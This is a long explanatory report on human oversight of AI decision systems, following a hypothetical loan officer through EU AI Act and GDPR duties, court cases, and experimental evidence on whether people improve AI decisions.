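Another method is to plant errors in the overseer's ordinary work. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that when an overseer misses too many, the organisation could give them a break, a different task or more training. If the bank planted one error in each officer's work every working day, it would have about 20 results per officer after a month. An officer who caught ten of the 20 would have an estimated catch rate of 50%, but the true rate could plausibly be between 30% and 70%. The bank should therefore wait several months before judging anybody.

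If the officer reviews 60 real files a day and 1% of the recommendations are wrong, adding one planted error a day raises the share of wrong recommendations he sees to about 2.6%. This gives him more reason to read carefully, but he may also override more correct recommendations, so the bank has to track his false override rate too. The planted errors need to resemble real ones, or the bank will learn only that he can spot obvious mistakes. The bank also has to make sure that no real applicant receives a planted decision. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could turn it into a performance target that people learn to game.

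### Rotation and practice without AI

Because attention fades over time, Mitchell and colleagues recommend breaks, shifts and rotating people between tasks, including between doing the same task with and without AI. Van de Sande and colleagues propose scheduled periods with the AI switched off, and separate audits of how well doctors perform with and without it. Neither group reports a trial of its proposals.

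The Polish study is a reason for caution about both. After the AI arrived, doctors still did nearly half of the colonoscopies in the study without it, so they had plenty of unaided practice, but their unaided detection rate fell anyway. If the AI caused the fall, alternating wasn't enough to prevent it. Otherwise, the study is no evidence that doctors need the practice.

Ordinary practice may lack feedback. A doctor who overlooks a growth usually doesn't find out that day, and a loan officer who works without the system on Fridays won't know which of his decisions were wrong. The bank could instead give him ten old applications a month for loans it made and whose outcomes it knows. He would decide each one without a recommendation and then see whether the borrower repaid. These exercises would leave out people the bank refused, so he would still get little practice at recognising a mistaken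 refusal.

### Designing the job

Overseers may also pay more attention if the job is worth doing. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, held workshops with four groups of three people from psychology and computer science. Participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check everything, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to check areas where they expected the AI to be weak, borderline marks, or tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade.

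Afterwards they said they needed a clear idea of their role, some insight into how the AI reached its marks, a meaningful contribution to the work, and contact with other overseers and with the AI. Faas and colleagues combined these answers with an established psychological model of good work, in which a job should be stimulating, let people master it, give them autonomy, connect them with others and make tolerable demands. This gave them 12 considerations for designing an overseer's screen.

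The workshops show what a small group of people wanted. Faas and colleagues didn't test whether the resulting designs help anyone catch errors. Some of the preferences could be harmful, since the tests that are pleasant to grade aren't necessarily the ones the AI gets wrong. In the experiments on cognitive forcing, people performed best with the designs they liked least. Still, boredom threatens an overseer's self-control, and a loan officer who handles some applications from the first document to the final letter would get regular practice and a more interesting day. The bank could test this change by planting the same kinds of error under the old job and the new one, then comparing the catch rates and false override rates.

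## What laws require of human overseers

From December 2027, a bank in the EU that adopts a new AI system to judge whether people can repay a loan will have to assign someone to oversee it, whether or not that person improves its decisions. This requirement comes from the EU AI Act, which classes some uses of AI as *high-risk* because they pose a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Annex III of the Act lists many of them, including credit scoring and certain uses in hiring, education, welfare, policing, migration and the courts. AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices, is also high-risk.

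### What the provider has to build

*Article 14* of the EU AI Act requires providers to ensure that people can effectively oversee a high-risk AI system while it is in use. Providers must build oversight features into the system, specify measures for the deployer to take, or do both. Article 14(4) lists five things the system must enable its overseers to do.

| Point | What the overseer must be able to do | What that could mean for the loan officer |
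|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for faults | He knows that it can't use notes in the file |
| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias | He knows that he may accept "refuse" and stop reading |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | He knows that 71% is the courier's estimated chance of repaying, and that the bank requires 80% |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | He can approve her loan |
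| (e) | Intervene, or stop the system safely | He can halt automatic refusals without losing the applications in the queue |

The first three points concern transparency and the last two concern control. All five apply only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a provider has some room to argue that a credit tool needs less oversight than a factory robot.

Point (b) names a psychological bias, which is unusual for a law. But it requires only that overseers can remain aware of the bias, and awareness may not be enough to overcome it, as the warning in *Check the box!* suggests.

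Point (d) is broad because it covers "any particular situation". It would rule out software that let the officer confirm refusals but not change them. Point (d) alone wouldn't rule out a target of 60 files a day, because Article 14 governs the system's design and the bank sets the target.

Article 14(5) adds a stricter rule for *remote biometric identification*, or recognising people from a distance, for example by matching faces in camera footage to a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it.

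The word "separately" is important because a second reviewer helps most when the two reviewers' mistakes are unrelated. Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms 20% of false matches. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will confirm only 4% of false matches. If the second reviewer sees the first one's answer and accepts it, the figure stays close to 20%. It will also be higher than 4% if both reviewers struggle with the same blurred photograph, even if they never speak to each other.

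The rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where two checks would be disproportionate under EU or national law. In these areas, a false match could lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry.

### What the deployer has to supply

The bank's main duty is in the European Commission's *Article 26*. Under paragraph 2, deployers must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support." Paragraph 2 is the closest the Act comes to competence matching, but it covers only the choice of overseer. It does not require the bank to find out which files its officers judge better than the system does.

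The Act doesn't specify how much competence overseers need. Its separate rule on *AI literacy*, in Article 4, is even weaker. Since the amendments of July 2026, providers and deployers must support the development of their staff's AI literacy but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Overseers of high-risk systems will still need the competence for their role, because Article 26 doesn't limit its requirement in this way.

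The paragraph doesn't mention time, but "support" could include enough time to read a file. The next paragraph preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources when it carries out the provider's oversight measures. A bank could rely on that to defend its target of 60 files a day. An applicant's lawyer could reply that an officer who needs 15 minutes for a file and gets eight lacks the necessary support.

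Other parts of Article 26 help with accountability. The bank will have to tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system to help decide about them. If the bank has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it will have to stop using the system and notify the provider and the authorities. Deployers must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, and banks must keep them as part of the records that financial law already requires. Those logs may record that the officer clicked "confirm" at 11:42 but not whether he opened the note about parental leave.

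These duties fall on the bank and the software company. The Act doesn't make the officer personally answerable for a mistaken refusal, which makes him less likely to become a moral crumple zone. It also has no provision about his motives, the last of Sterz's four conditions for effective oversight.

### The courier's right to an explanation

The European Commission's *Article 86* gives the courier the right to ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions that a deployer bases on the output of most Annex III systems, if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.

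An explanation would help her most if it showed that the bank had counted her parental leave as a loss of income. But Article 86 doesn't entitle her to a new decision. To get one, she would have to take the explanation to the bank's complaints department, an ombudsman or a court and rely on some other right.

It isn't clear whether she can use Article 86 yet. The Act's general start date was 2 August 2026, and the amendments that postponed the rules for high-risk systems do not mention Article 86. But they postpone the article that determines which systems are high-risk. Until that article applies, a bank could argue that no system counts as high-risk and that she therefore cannot use Article 86.

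### Dates and standards

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 made those amendments, and the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces its full text. Articles 14 and 26 will apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The regulation came into force on 27 July 2026. The Annex III rules were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, and some news coverage still gives that date.

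If a high-risk system is on the market before the relevant start date, the Act applies to its operators only once the system's design changes significantly. A bank that installs its credit system in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design could therefore avoid these duties indefinitely. For systems intended for public authorities, providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed.

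One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. A *harmonised standard* turns a general legal duty into detailed requirements, and authorities presume that a provider who follows it complies with the corresponding part of the law. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had completed one harmonised standard for the Act, EN 18286. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a standard for providers' quality management systems, the procedures a company uses to control the quality of its work. It took legal effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

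The standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, is still a draft. DIN, the German standards institute, took comments on it until 7 October 2026. The table of contents in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) suggests that the standard will be fairly practical, with headings for reaction time, overload, testing for automation bias, and the independence of people who review biometric matches. It also separates disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, which Article 14 lists together.

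ISO/IEC 42105, an international guidance document on human oversight, went through a public consultation that DIN's *Information technology* (2025) lists as ending in February 2026. The *Human oversight guideline* (2025) from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, offers practical recommendations until the harmonised standards arrive.

### Two legal roles for the same officer

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives the overseer a different role. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. It allows exceptions when the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. A bank that relies on contract or consent must at least let the applicant obtain human intervention, express her view and contest the decision.

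If a person is meaningfully involved, the decision is no longer solely automated, and Article 22 doesn't apply. Under guidelines that European data protection authorities finalised in 2018, the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. An employee who routinely applies the machine's result without any real influence on it isn't meaningfully involved.

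If software alone refuses the courier, Article 22 gives her the right to have a person review the decision. She loses that right if an officer reads her file properly and still gets it wrong, although she needs a second look just as much. Under the GDPR, the officer's review substitutes for an appeal, which is reasonable only if the review is good.

Under the AI Act, by contrast, adding an officer doesn't take the system outside the rules. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which a person's involvement can't change. Oversight is one of the duties that follow from being high-risk, so it can't also be a way to avoid them. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) states that there is no human-in-the-loop exemption.

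What people do with a system's output can still indirectly help a provider show that the system is not high-risk. Article 6(3) exempts some Annex III systems that do minor work, such as performing a narrow procedural task or preparing material for a human assessment. But the exemption never covers *profiling*, which means using personal data to evaluate someone. The bank's system evaluates the courier's finances, so it would remain high-risk even if an officer made every decision himself.

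The courier is self-employed, and the draft also counts sole traders as natural persons, whom the credit-scoring category protects. But it gives an example of a system outside that category, which scores a small business owner using only business data. The system that scored the courier used her personal income, so it probably falls inside the category. A lender that considered only her delivery contracts and fuel bills might not have the same duties when financing the same van.

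Companies can't yet treat the draft as settled. The European Commission published it on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 June. Kowalski (2026), a partner at the law firm DAC Beachcroft, still called it draft guidance in mid-August, and SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) notes that the final version has no formal timetable. Even the final guidelines will not bind the EU's Court of Justice. The Commission also plans separate guidelines on how to meet the high-risk requirements, which would be the natural place to explain what effective oversight involves.

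### How courts test involvement

The leading case on Article 22 began when a German woman failed to get a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA supplied information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and how it had reached her score. It gave her the score and a general outline of its method but would not disclose how it weighted the factors. SCHUFA argued that it only produced scores and that lenders made the decisions.

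In December 2023 the Court of Justice rejected that argument in case C-634/21. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low. The judges also worried that applicants would lack protection if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, because they couldn't get an explanation from SCHUFA and the lender wouldn't have the information to give them one.

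The test therefore depends on how closely the result follows the score, not just on whether a bank employee is involved. The judgment concerned a score that one company produced and another used, whereas the courier's bank runs its own system. Still, if the bank's officers refuse nearly everyone with a low score, she has a good argument that the score decided her case.

A high rate of agreement is imperfect evidence, though, because even a careful officer will confirm nearly everything if the system is nearly always right. A court would also need to know how the officers reached their decisions.

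In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered whether Uber's staff had played a meaningful part in closing several drivers' accounts. Uber's software had found signs of fraud, and the company said that members of a specialist risk team had reviewed the cases. A lower court had accepted this, but the appeal court did not, because Uber hadn't shown that the staff's involvement was much more than symbolic.

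After the Uber ruling, a company that wants to rely on human involvement should be able to show what the reviewer knew, what they examined and whether they could have reached a different answer. A policy stating that staff review every case is not enough. However, the court was deciding whether people had really taken part, and a company could prove that they had even if they misjudged most of the cases.

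A later judgment, involving the credit assessor Dun & Bradstreet Austria, strengthens the right to an explanation. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. In February 2025 the Court of Justice held that people in her position are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complex formula isn't enough, but the Court suggested that it could be enough to tell someone how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to the counterfactual explanation the courier might receive. This right applies to solely automated decisions, so Article 86 of the AI Act will matter most to people whose cases an officer really reviewed.

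### Britain and California

The UK inherited the EU's Article 22 and has since replaced it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose new rules took effect in February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement.

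British organisations may now make most significant decisions by software alone, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data such as health records. In return, they must tell people about such decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. If the courier's bank were British, it could refuse her without involving an officer, as long as she could get a person to reconsider. The overseer would then see only the cases of people who complained.

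California has written the most specific definition. Its privacy regulations cover *automated decisionmaking technology*, which replaces or substantially replaces a human decision. A business avoids that label if a human reviewer meets three conditions:

- The reviewer knows how to interpret and use the output to make the decision.
- The reviewer analyses the output and any other information relevant to making or changing the decision.
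- The reviewer has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

Suppose a Californian employer uses AI to rank job applicants, and a manager rejects everyone in the bottom half without opening their applications. The manager may understand the ranking and have the authority to ignore it, but still fails the second condition. The employer must therefore notify applicants about the technology and, unless an exception applies, let them opt out. Businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

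An earlier draft of the regulations also covered technology whose output was a key factor in a human's decision, but the final version does not. An employer whose manager reads each application but nearly always follows the ranking can now argue that it isn't using automated decisionmaking technology. Under the reasoning in SCHUFA, the same practice could count against a company in Europe.

The second condition still improves on rules that require only authority. A loan officer who confirmed the refusal of the courier's loan application without reading the note about parental leave would fail it, because he hadn't analysed relevant information. But that would be hard to prove without a record of what he opened, and an officer who read the note but misunderstood it would pass.

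### What the laws leave unmeasured

The EDPS's 2025 paper warns regulators against assuming that oversight works because it is formally in place. In the paper's examples, Polish job-centre advisers had the kind of authority that Article 26 demands, and experienced radiologists had the competence, but neither was enough to make oversight reliable.

Regulators can check compliance in two broad ways, according to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025). They can use a checklist, with items such as whether the overseer has been made aware of the tendency to trust AI too much, or they can test whether oversight works in the setting where it takes place. The paper predicts that future practice will fall somewhere between the two.

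A checklist is a cheap way to find a missing override button or an overseer with no training. But two banks with the same software, training course and written policy would get the same result, even if officers at one catch half of the system's errors and officers at the other catch 5%. Testing the officers could reveal the difference, but it costs more, and someone has to decide what catch rate is good enough. That depends on how often the system errs and how much harm each kind of mistake does, so a single legal minimum for hospitals, banks and border posts would make little sense.

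The draft European standard has a heading on testing for automation bias, which suggests that some measurement may be coming. The provider would probably run these tests, perhaps on 30 volunteers with plenty of time. The results would be a poor guide to how a bank officer in his third year handles his fiftieth file of the day.

The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to declare how accurate those systems are. The Act, the GDPR, the British rules and California's regulations have no matching requirement for the accuracy of the person and the system together. A bank could therefore know from the instructions that its system is right 90% of the time, assign a trained officer with full authority to override it, and never find out whether the officer's review raises or lowers that figure.

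## What controlled experiments show

A bank rarely learns which of its loan refusals were mistaken. Researchers avoid this problem by using cases whose right answers they already know. They ask some people to decide alone and others to decide with an AI, and in the best experiments they also record how well the AI does by itself.

### Augmentation and synergy

*Augmentation* means that a person with AI does better than the person alone. *Synergy* also requires the two together to do better than the AI alone. Suppose loan officers get an average of 88 out of 100 test files right on their own and 92 with an AI system, while the system alone gets 95. The system augments the officers, but there is no synergy because it gets three more files right alone than the officers do with its help.

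If the law or the bank's own policy requires an officer to decide every application, the bank can judge whether the system is worth buying by augmentation, which is how much better officers decide with the system than without it. If the system could decide by itself, the bank has to compare the results of officers using the system with those of the system alone to find out whether the officers' review is worth having. Many experiments never test the AI alone, so they can't answer that question.

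Experiments also measure different things, such as accuracy, speed or the quality of an essay. To combine them, statisticians put the results on a common scale. *Hedges' g* is the difference between two groups' average scores, *M*₁ and *M*₂, divided by the standard deviation of scores within the groups, *s*:

*g* = *J*(*M*₁ − *M*₂)/*s*

*J* = 1 − 3/(4*N* − 9)

*J* corrects for the tendency of small samples to exaggerate the difference, and *N* is the total number of people in the two groups. If officers' scores have a standard deviation of 8 files and each group has 25 officers, *J* is about 0.98, and the four-file improvement gives a *g* of about 0.49. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If the officers' scores varied half as much, the same four files would give a *g* of about 0.98, so readers can't tell from *g* alone how many applicants got a better decision.

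### The average result

A *meta-analysis* pools the results of many experiments. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, three researchers at MIT, published two on people working with AI. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* appeared in 2024, and *AutoAnalysis*, which is limited to generative AI (the kind that produces text or images), followed in October 2026. An *effect size* is the result of one comparison, and a single experiment can supply several. Ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

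| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Effect sizes for augmentation | 370 | 1,955 |
| People with AI against people alone | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Effect sizes for synergy | 370 | 171 |
| People with AI against the better of the two | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

AI helped people in both analyses. A *g* of 0.53 means that, if scores follow a normal curve, the average person with AI did better than about 70% of people without it. But on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. The two sets of studies barely overlap, so the second analysis is close to an independent test of the first. Better AI has not eliminated the shortfall, though the confidence intervals are too wide to conclude that it has grown.

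The negative figures compare the combination of person and AI with whichever did better alone. Where the person did better, the combination can therefore fall short of the person and still improve on the AI. The experiments in which the AI did better alone are needed to tell whether people made its decisions worse.

### Who is better alone

In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues split experiments that combined people with AI by whether the person or the AI did better alone. The combination did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54), but it beat both when the person was better (*g* = 0.46). They suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves or the AI.

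In two tasks from *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023), participants recruited online either judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or identified birds in photographs.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People who were poor at spotting fake reviews improved with the AI's help but would have done better to accept all its answers. People who were good at recognising birds scored higher with the AI's help than either they or the AI did alone.

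The experiment's design complicates this explanation. Cabrera and colleagues simulated the AI and concentrated its mistakes in certain kinds of item. Each person saw 30 items, and the AI got 19 of the 20 ordinary ones right but only 3 of the 10 in two difficult groups. The 69% and 90% in the table are for participants who also saw a warning beside those ten items, for example that the AI confused two species of woodpecker 80% of the time. Participants who saw the AI's answers without warnings did not do significantly better overall on either task than people working alone.

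In the woodpecker task, participants who saw no warnings did worse than people with no AI at all. They could tell the birds apart, but they accepted the AI's answer instead of looking. Warnings removed this disadvantage. In the hotel review task, warnings did not significantly change scores on the reviews they appeared on, probably because participants who knew the AI was likely to be wrong still couldn't tell a real review from a fake. Their overall scores rose because they followed the AI more on the reviews without warnings.

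Yet the hotel participants had enough information to beat the AI. Each review was either genuine or fake, so if the AI was right about only 20% of reviews with many exclamation marks, the opposite answer was right about 80% of them. A participant who reversed the AI's answers on all ten flagged reviews and accepted its answers on the other twenty would have got 26 of 30 right, or 87%, without any skill at spotting fakes. An organisation that knows where its system usually fails may do better to change the system's output in those cases than to warn its overseers and rely on them to respond correctly.

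The bird result is also uncertain, because each group had about 25 people and the confidence interval for the improvement over working alone runs from about zero to 16 percentage points. In a third task, labelling satellite images, people were right about 90% of the time without help, and neither the AI nor the warnings made a significant difference.

The 2026 analysis gives less support to the encouraging half of the 2024 result, that people and AI together do better than either alone when the people are better than the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues again found that people gained a lot from AI when the AI alone outperformed them, but they did not find a similarly large gain when the people were better. In those experiments, synergy would require the pair to outperform the person alone. A bank whose officers are better than its system therefore can't count on the two together outperforming the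 officers alone.

### Decisions and creative work

Synergy also depended on the type of task. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) put it at −0.27 for decision tasks, in which people choose from a fixed set of options, and 0.19 for creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image. The difference was statistically significant, but the gain on creation tasks could be due to chance because it rests on only 34 effect sizes. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work is easier to divide between a person and an AI. A person can supply the idea for a picture and let the AI fill in the details, whereas in most decision experiments the person and the AI each make the whole decision and the person then chooses between their answers.

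Most oversight involves decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, so the less favourable figure is the relevant one. But the difference between task types may partly reflect whether people or AI are better at the task. In the 2026 analysis, AI alone beat people alone by a wider margin on decisions than on creative work, where the two did about equally well. The average for decision tasks therefore comes mostly from tasks where the person had little to add.

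### Dividing the work and explaining the answer

The two analyses disagree about division of labour and explanations. The 2024 analysis included only three experiments that gave people and AI separate parts of a task in advance. Their average synergy was 0.22, with a confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.87, too wide to support any conclusion. With more studies in 2026, Vaccaro and colleagues found that dividing the work was associated with more augmentation and synergy. That fits the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, in which nearly all the benefit came from giving each statement to either the person or the AI.

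In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor confidence scores significantly affected how well people and AI performed together, and they advised researchers to pay less attention to both. A 2026 paper associates explanations with greater augmentation (people with AI outperforming people alone), but doesn't report the same for synergy (people with AI outperforming both people alone and AI alone). The gain in augmentation is weak evidence that explanations help overseers, because it could come from the effect that Bansal and colleagues found, in which explanations make people agree with the AI more often, whether or not it is right.

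All these comparisons are exploratory. The 2026 analysis tested each feature separately and made no correction for the number of tests. If someone tests 20 features that make no difference, about one will pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. The link between division of labour and synergy, with a *p* value of 0.031, could be due to chance in this way. Features also occur together, since researchers who divide the work carefully may also choose tasks that suit it.

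### How far the averages apply to overseers

Results vary widely between studies. In the 2026 analysis, about 93% of the variation in augmentation and 94% of the variation in synergy reflects real differences between studies rather than chance. Some combinations of people and AI probably achieve synergy, and others probably do much worse than the average of −0.35. A hospital therefore can't use that average to predict how its own radiologists would perform with AI.

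The synergy figure also comes from only 54 of the 451 experiments in the 2026 analysis, because the rest had no score for the AI alone. Those 54 may not be typical. When Vaccaro and colleagues left out eight with unusual results, the figure shrank to −0.20 but was still clearly negative. The augmentation figure may be too high, because smaller experiments reported larger benefits, as happens when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished.

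AI agents did most of the work for the 2026 analysis, searching for papers, deciding which to include and copying out the numbers. The system will repeat this as new studies appear. The three researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, and an AI model from a different company checked another 30. That model found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. This is reassuring, but finding no mistakes in 30 papers is still compatible with mistakes in as many as one paper in ten. Such mistakes would be unlikely to reverse an average over hundreds of experiments, but they could affect a comparison based on a handful.

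More fundamentally, few participants in these experiments were overseers. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the person gave the final answer after receiving the AI's input, which is closer to the job of a loan officer in the loop than to that of an analyst on the loop. Participants usually had no responsibility for the AI's performance and little experience of its mistakes. Many were online workers hired for a short task, and in the 2026 analysis such workers gained less from AI than other people did. Trained overseers might do better, although loan officers with 60 files a day might do worse than volunteers with time to spare.

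The averages also don't separate catch rates from false override rates, so a bank can't tell from them which it needs to improve.

### Fair and discriminatory advice

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested oversight with the hiring and credit professionals who, the EDPS noted, put their company's interests ahead of fairness. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes how the experiment worked.

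The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. To measure how well each applicant would do a job, they counted how many sets of four numbers the applicant could add up in five minutes. To measure how reliably each would repay a loan, they lent each applicant 100 units of experimental money, which grew to 300, and let the applicant decide how much to return. The researchers then trained AI models to predict the results. A "generic" version used gender, nationality, age, education, income and an interview score. A "fair" version left out gender and nationality.

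Next, 1,411 professionals in hiring and banking each chose between two applicants 12 times. About a third worked without AI, a third with the fair version and a third with the generic one. The professionals earned more if the applicant they chose had done more sums or returned more money. Those with AI saw its grade for each applicant and how each characteristic had contributed to it. The researchers also told them that relying on the generic version might lead them to discriminate, and that the fair version would prevent this.

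The warning did not change how closely the professionals followed the AI. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps above the other's, they chose the better-graded applicant only about 55% of the time, whichever version they had, compared with 50% by chance. Most would have earned significantly more by following the AI every time, and those with AI earned no more than those without it.

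The AI still affected who got chosen. Without AI, the professionals favoured women over men and Germans over Italians. The fair AI eliminated the bias against men but did not reduce the bias against Italians. The generic AI strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans, and professionals who used it discriminated against women and Italians. The professionals' own preferences for certain kinds of applicant affected their choices about equally in all three groups.

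Oversight therefore failed both when the AI was discriminatory, because it still influenced the professionals, and when it was fair, because they overrode it partly to suit their own preferences. They followed the generic AI so rarely that they probably reduced the effect of its bias toward men, but the result was still biased against women. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination. It recommends clear guidance on when to override, continued monitoring of outcomes, and giving people data on their own decisions and possible biases.

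The incentives limit what the experiment can show about people's willingness to be fair. The professionals were paid for picking strong performers but not for treating applicants equally, and the generic AI was the more accurate of the two, at about 91% against 85% on the researchers' data. Someone who followed it may have noticed the bias and chosen the money anyway. Bank officers who are paid for profitable loans face the same choice. The experiment also didn't test whether professionals would reverse an AI decision that would otherwise stand, because they were only picking between two strangers on a screen. In interviews afterwards, participants said they could judge an applicant's particular situation better than an AI, but the experiment gave them no information about applicants' situations.

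### Unequal use of the same score

An earlier experiment produced a similar result with risk scores for criminal defendants. In Green and Chen's *Disparate Interactions* (2019), 554 people recruited online each read short profiles of 25 real defendants whom American courts had released before trial. Participants estimated the chance that each defendant would be arrested again or fail to appear in court. Half saw only the profiles, and the rest also saw an algorithm's predictions.

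Participants earned more for accurate estimates, according to the formula:

reward = 1 − (prediction − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the defendant broke the terms of release and 0 if not. Someone who predicted a 30% risk for a defendant who broke no terms would score 0.91, and someone who predicted 80% would score 0.36.

| Who made the prediction | Average reward | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
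| People alone | 0.756 | 17.7% |
| People with the algorithm | 0.786 | 14.8% |
| Algorithm alone | 0.807 | 10.1% |

A false positive here is a defendant wrongly rated as likely to break the terms. The algorithm improved people's predictions, but they gained only about 60% of the extra reward they would have got by copying it. They also couldn't judge the accuracy of their own predictions or the algorithm's. More confident participants did slightly worse, and participants' ratings of the algorithm's accuracy had no significant relationship with its actual accuracy on the defendants they saw.

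The algorithm used neither race nor gender, but participants saw both. When the algorithm predicted a higher risk than people would have estimated on their own, it raised their estimates more for black defendants than for white ones. Participants also set their estimates above the algorithm's prediction for 30% of black defendants and 22% of white ones. This seems to be partly because they raised their estimates for defendants with more previous arrests and convictions, which the algorithm had already counted. Black defendants in the data had more of both on average, so counting them twice widened the gap.

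A loan officer could make the same mistake without any hostility towards the applicant, by marking the courier down for being self-employed when the system has already done so. Telling officers which facts the score already includes might help, though the experiment didn't test this.

The participants were members of the public, and judges may behave differently. *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, a follow-up by Green and Chen that covered pretrial release and loan applications, tested several ways of presenting the algorithm's advice. Almost all of them made people more accurate than they were alone. But people did not adjust their reliance on the algorithm to how well it performed under any of them, and their use of it remained racially biased in both settings.

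### Helping people find errors

If people are poor at noticing an AI's mistakes on their own, they might do better with help. *Scalable oversight* is the study of how people can check AI systems that know more than they do. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested two simple forms of help on questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers, and participants knew that the AI was usually but not always right.

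In the first study, 192 people answered four questions each. For each one, they gave an answer, questioned an OpenAI chatbot from 2023 for as long as they liked, and then answered again. Before the conversation, half of them read arguments that the AI had written for both answers. The researchers chose the questions so that the AI's own answer was right for exactly three of each person's four.

After the conversations, participants were right 71% of the time, up from about 55% but below the AI's 75%. Each person faced one wrong AI answer, and 72 of the 192 (37.5%) ended up with the right one. Their overall accuracy implies that they also rejected about 18% of the AI's right answers. Because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, rejecting right answers lowered their accuracy more than correcting wrong ones raised it.

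Even 37.5% overstates how often participants found an error by questioning the chatbot. In 20 of the 72 cases, the chatbot gave the right answer during the conversation, although it had given the wrong one when the researchers tested it. In another 12, participants had clicked the wrong option, already knew or looked up the answer, or learned nothing useful. In the remaining 40, about a fifth of all the chatbot's errors, participants got it to contradict itself or pieced the answer together from its replies. They would have fewer contradictions to find with a more consistent chatbot.

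People who read arguments for both answers caught significantly more of the AI's errors. They were right 73% of the time overall, against 69% for the others, but that difference could be due to chance. They also moved less towards the AI's answer in general, so the arguments may have made them more sceptical as well as better at spotting mistakes. The researchers did not find that they were less accurate when the AI was right. An officer could likewise read the best case for approving the courier alongside the case for refusing her.

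In the second study, people had far more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. For each question, they saw the AI's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half also got a list of points to investigate, written by the same AI. The lists did not help. People with them were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those without. Experts judged that only about 40% of the suggested points would lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

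After those 16 hours of research per person, both groups were about as accurate as someone who accepted every AI answer without reading it. Research also made people more confident in the AI's wrong answers. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. A long AI answer contains many true statements even when its conclusion is false, and confirming each one can make the conclusion seem safer. In the later part of the study, a $15 bonus for each right answer did not prevent this. Ten people who did the research without seeing any AI answer averaged 73%, and the best two beat all 106 other participants. That group is too small to prove much, but its results are a reason to test whether some overseers should investigate before they see the AI's conclusion.

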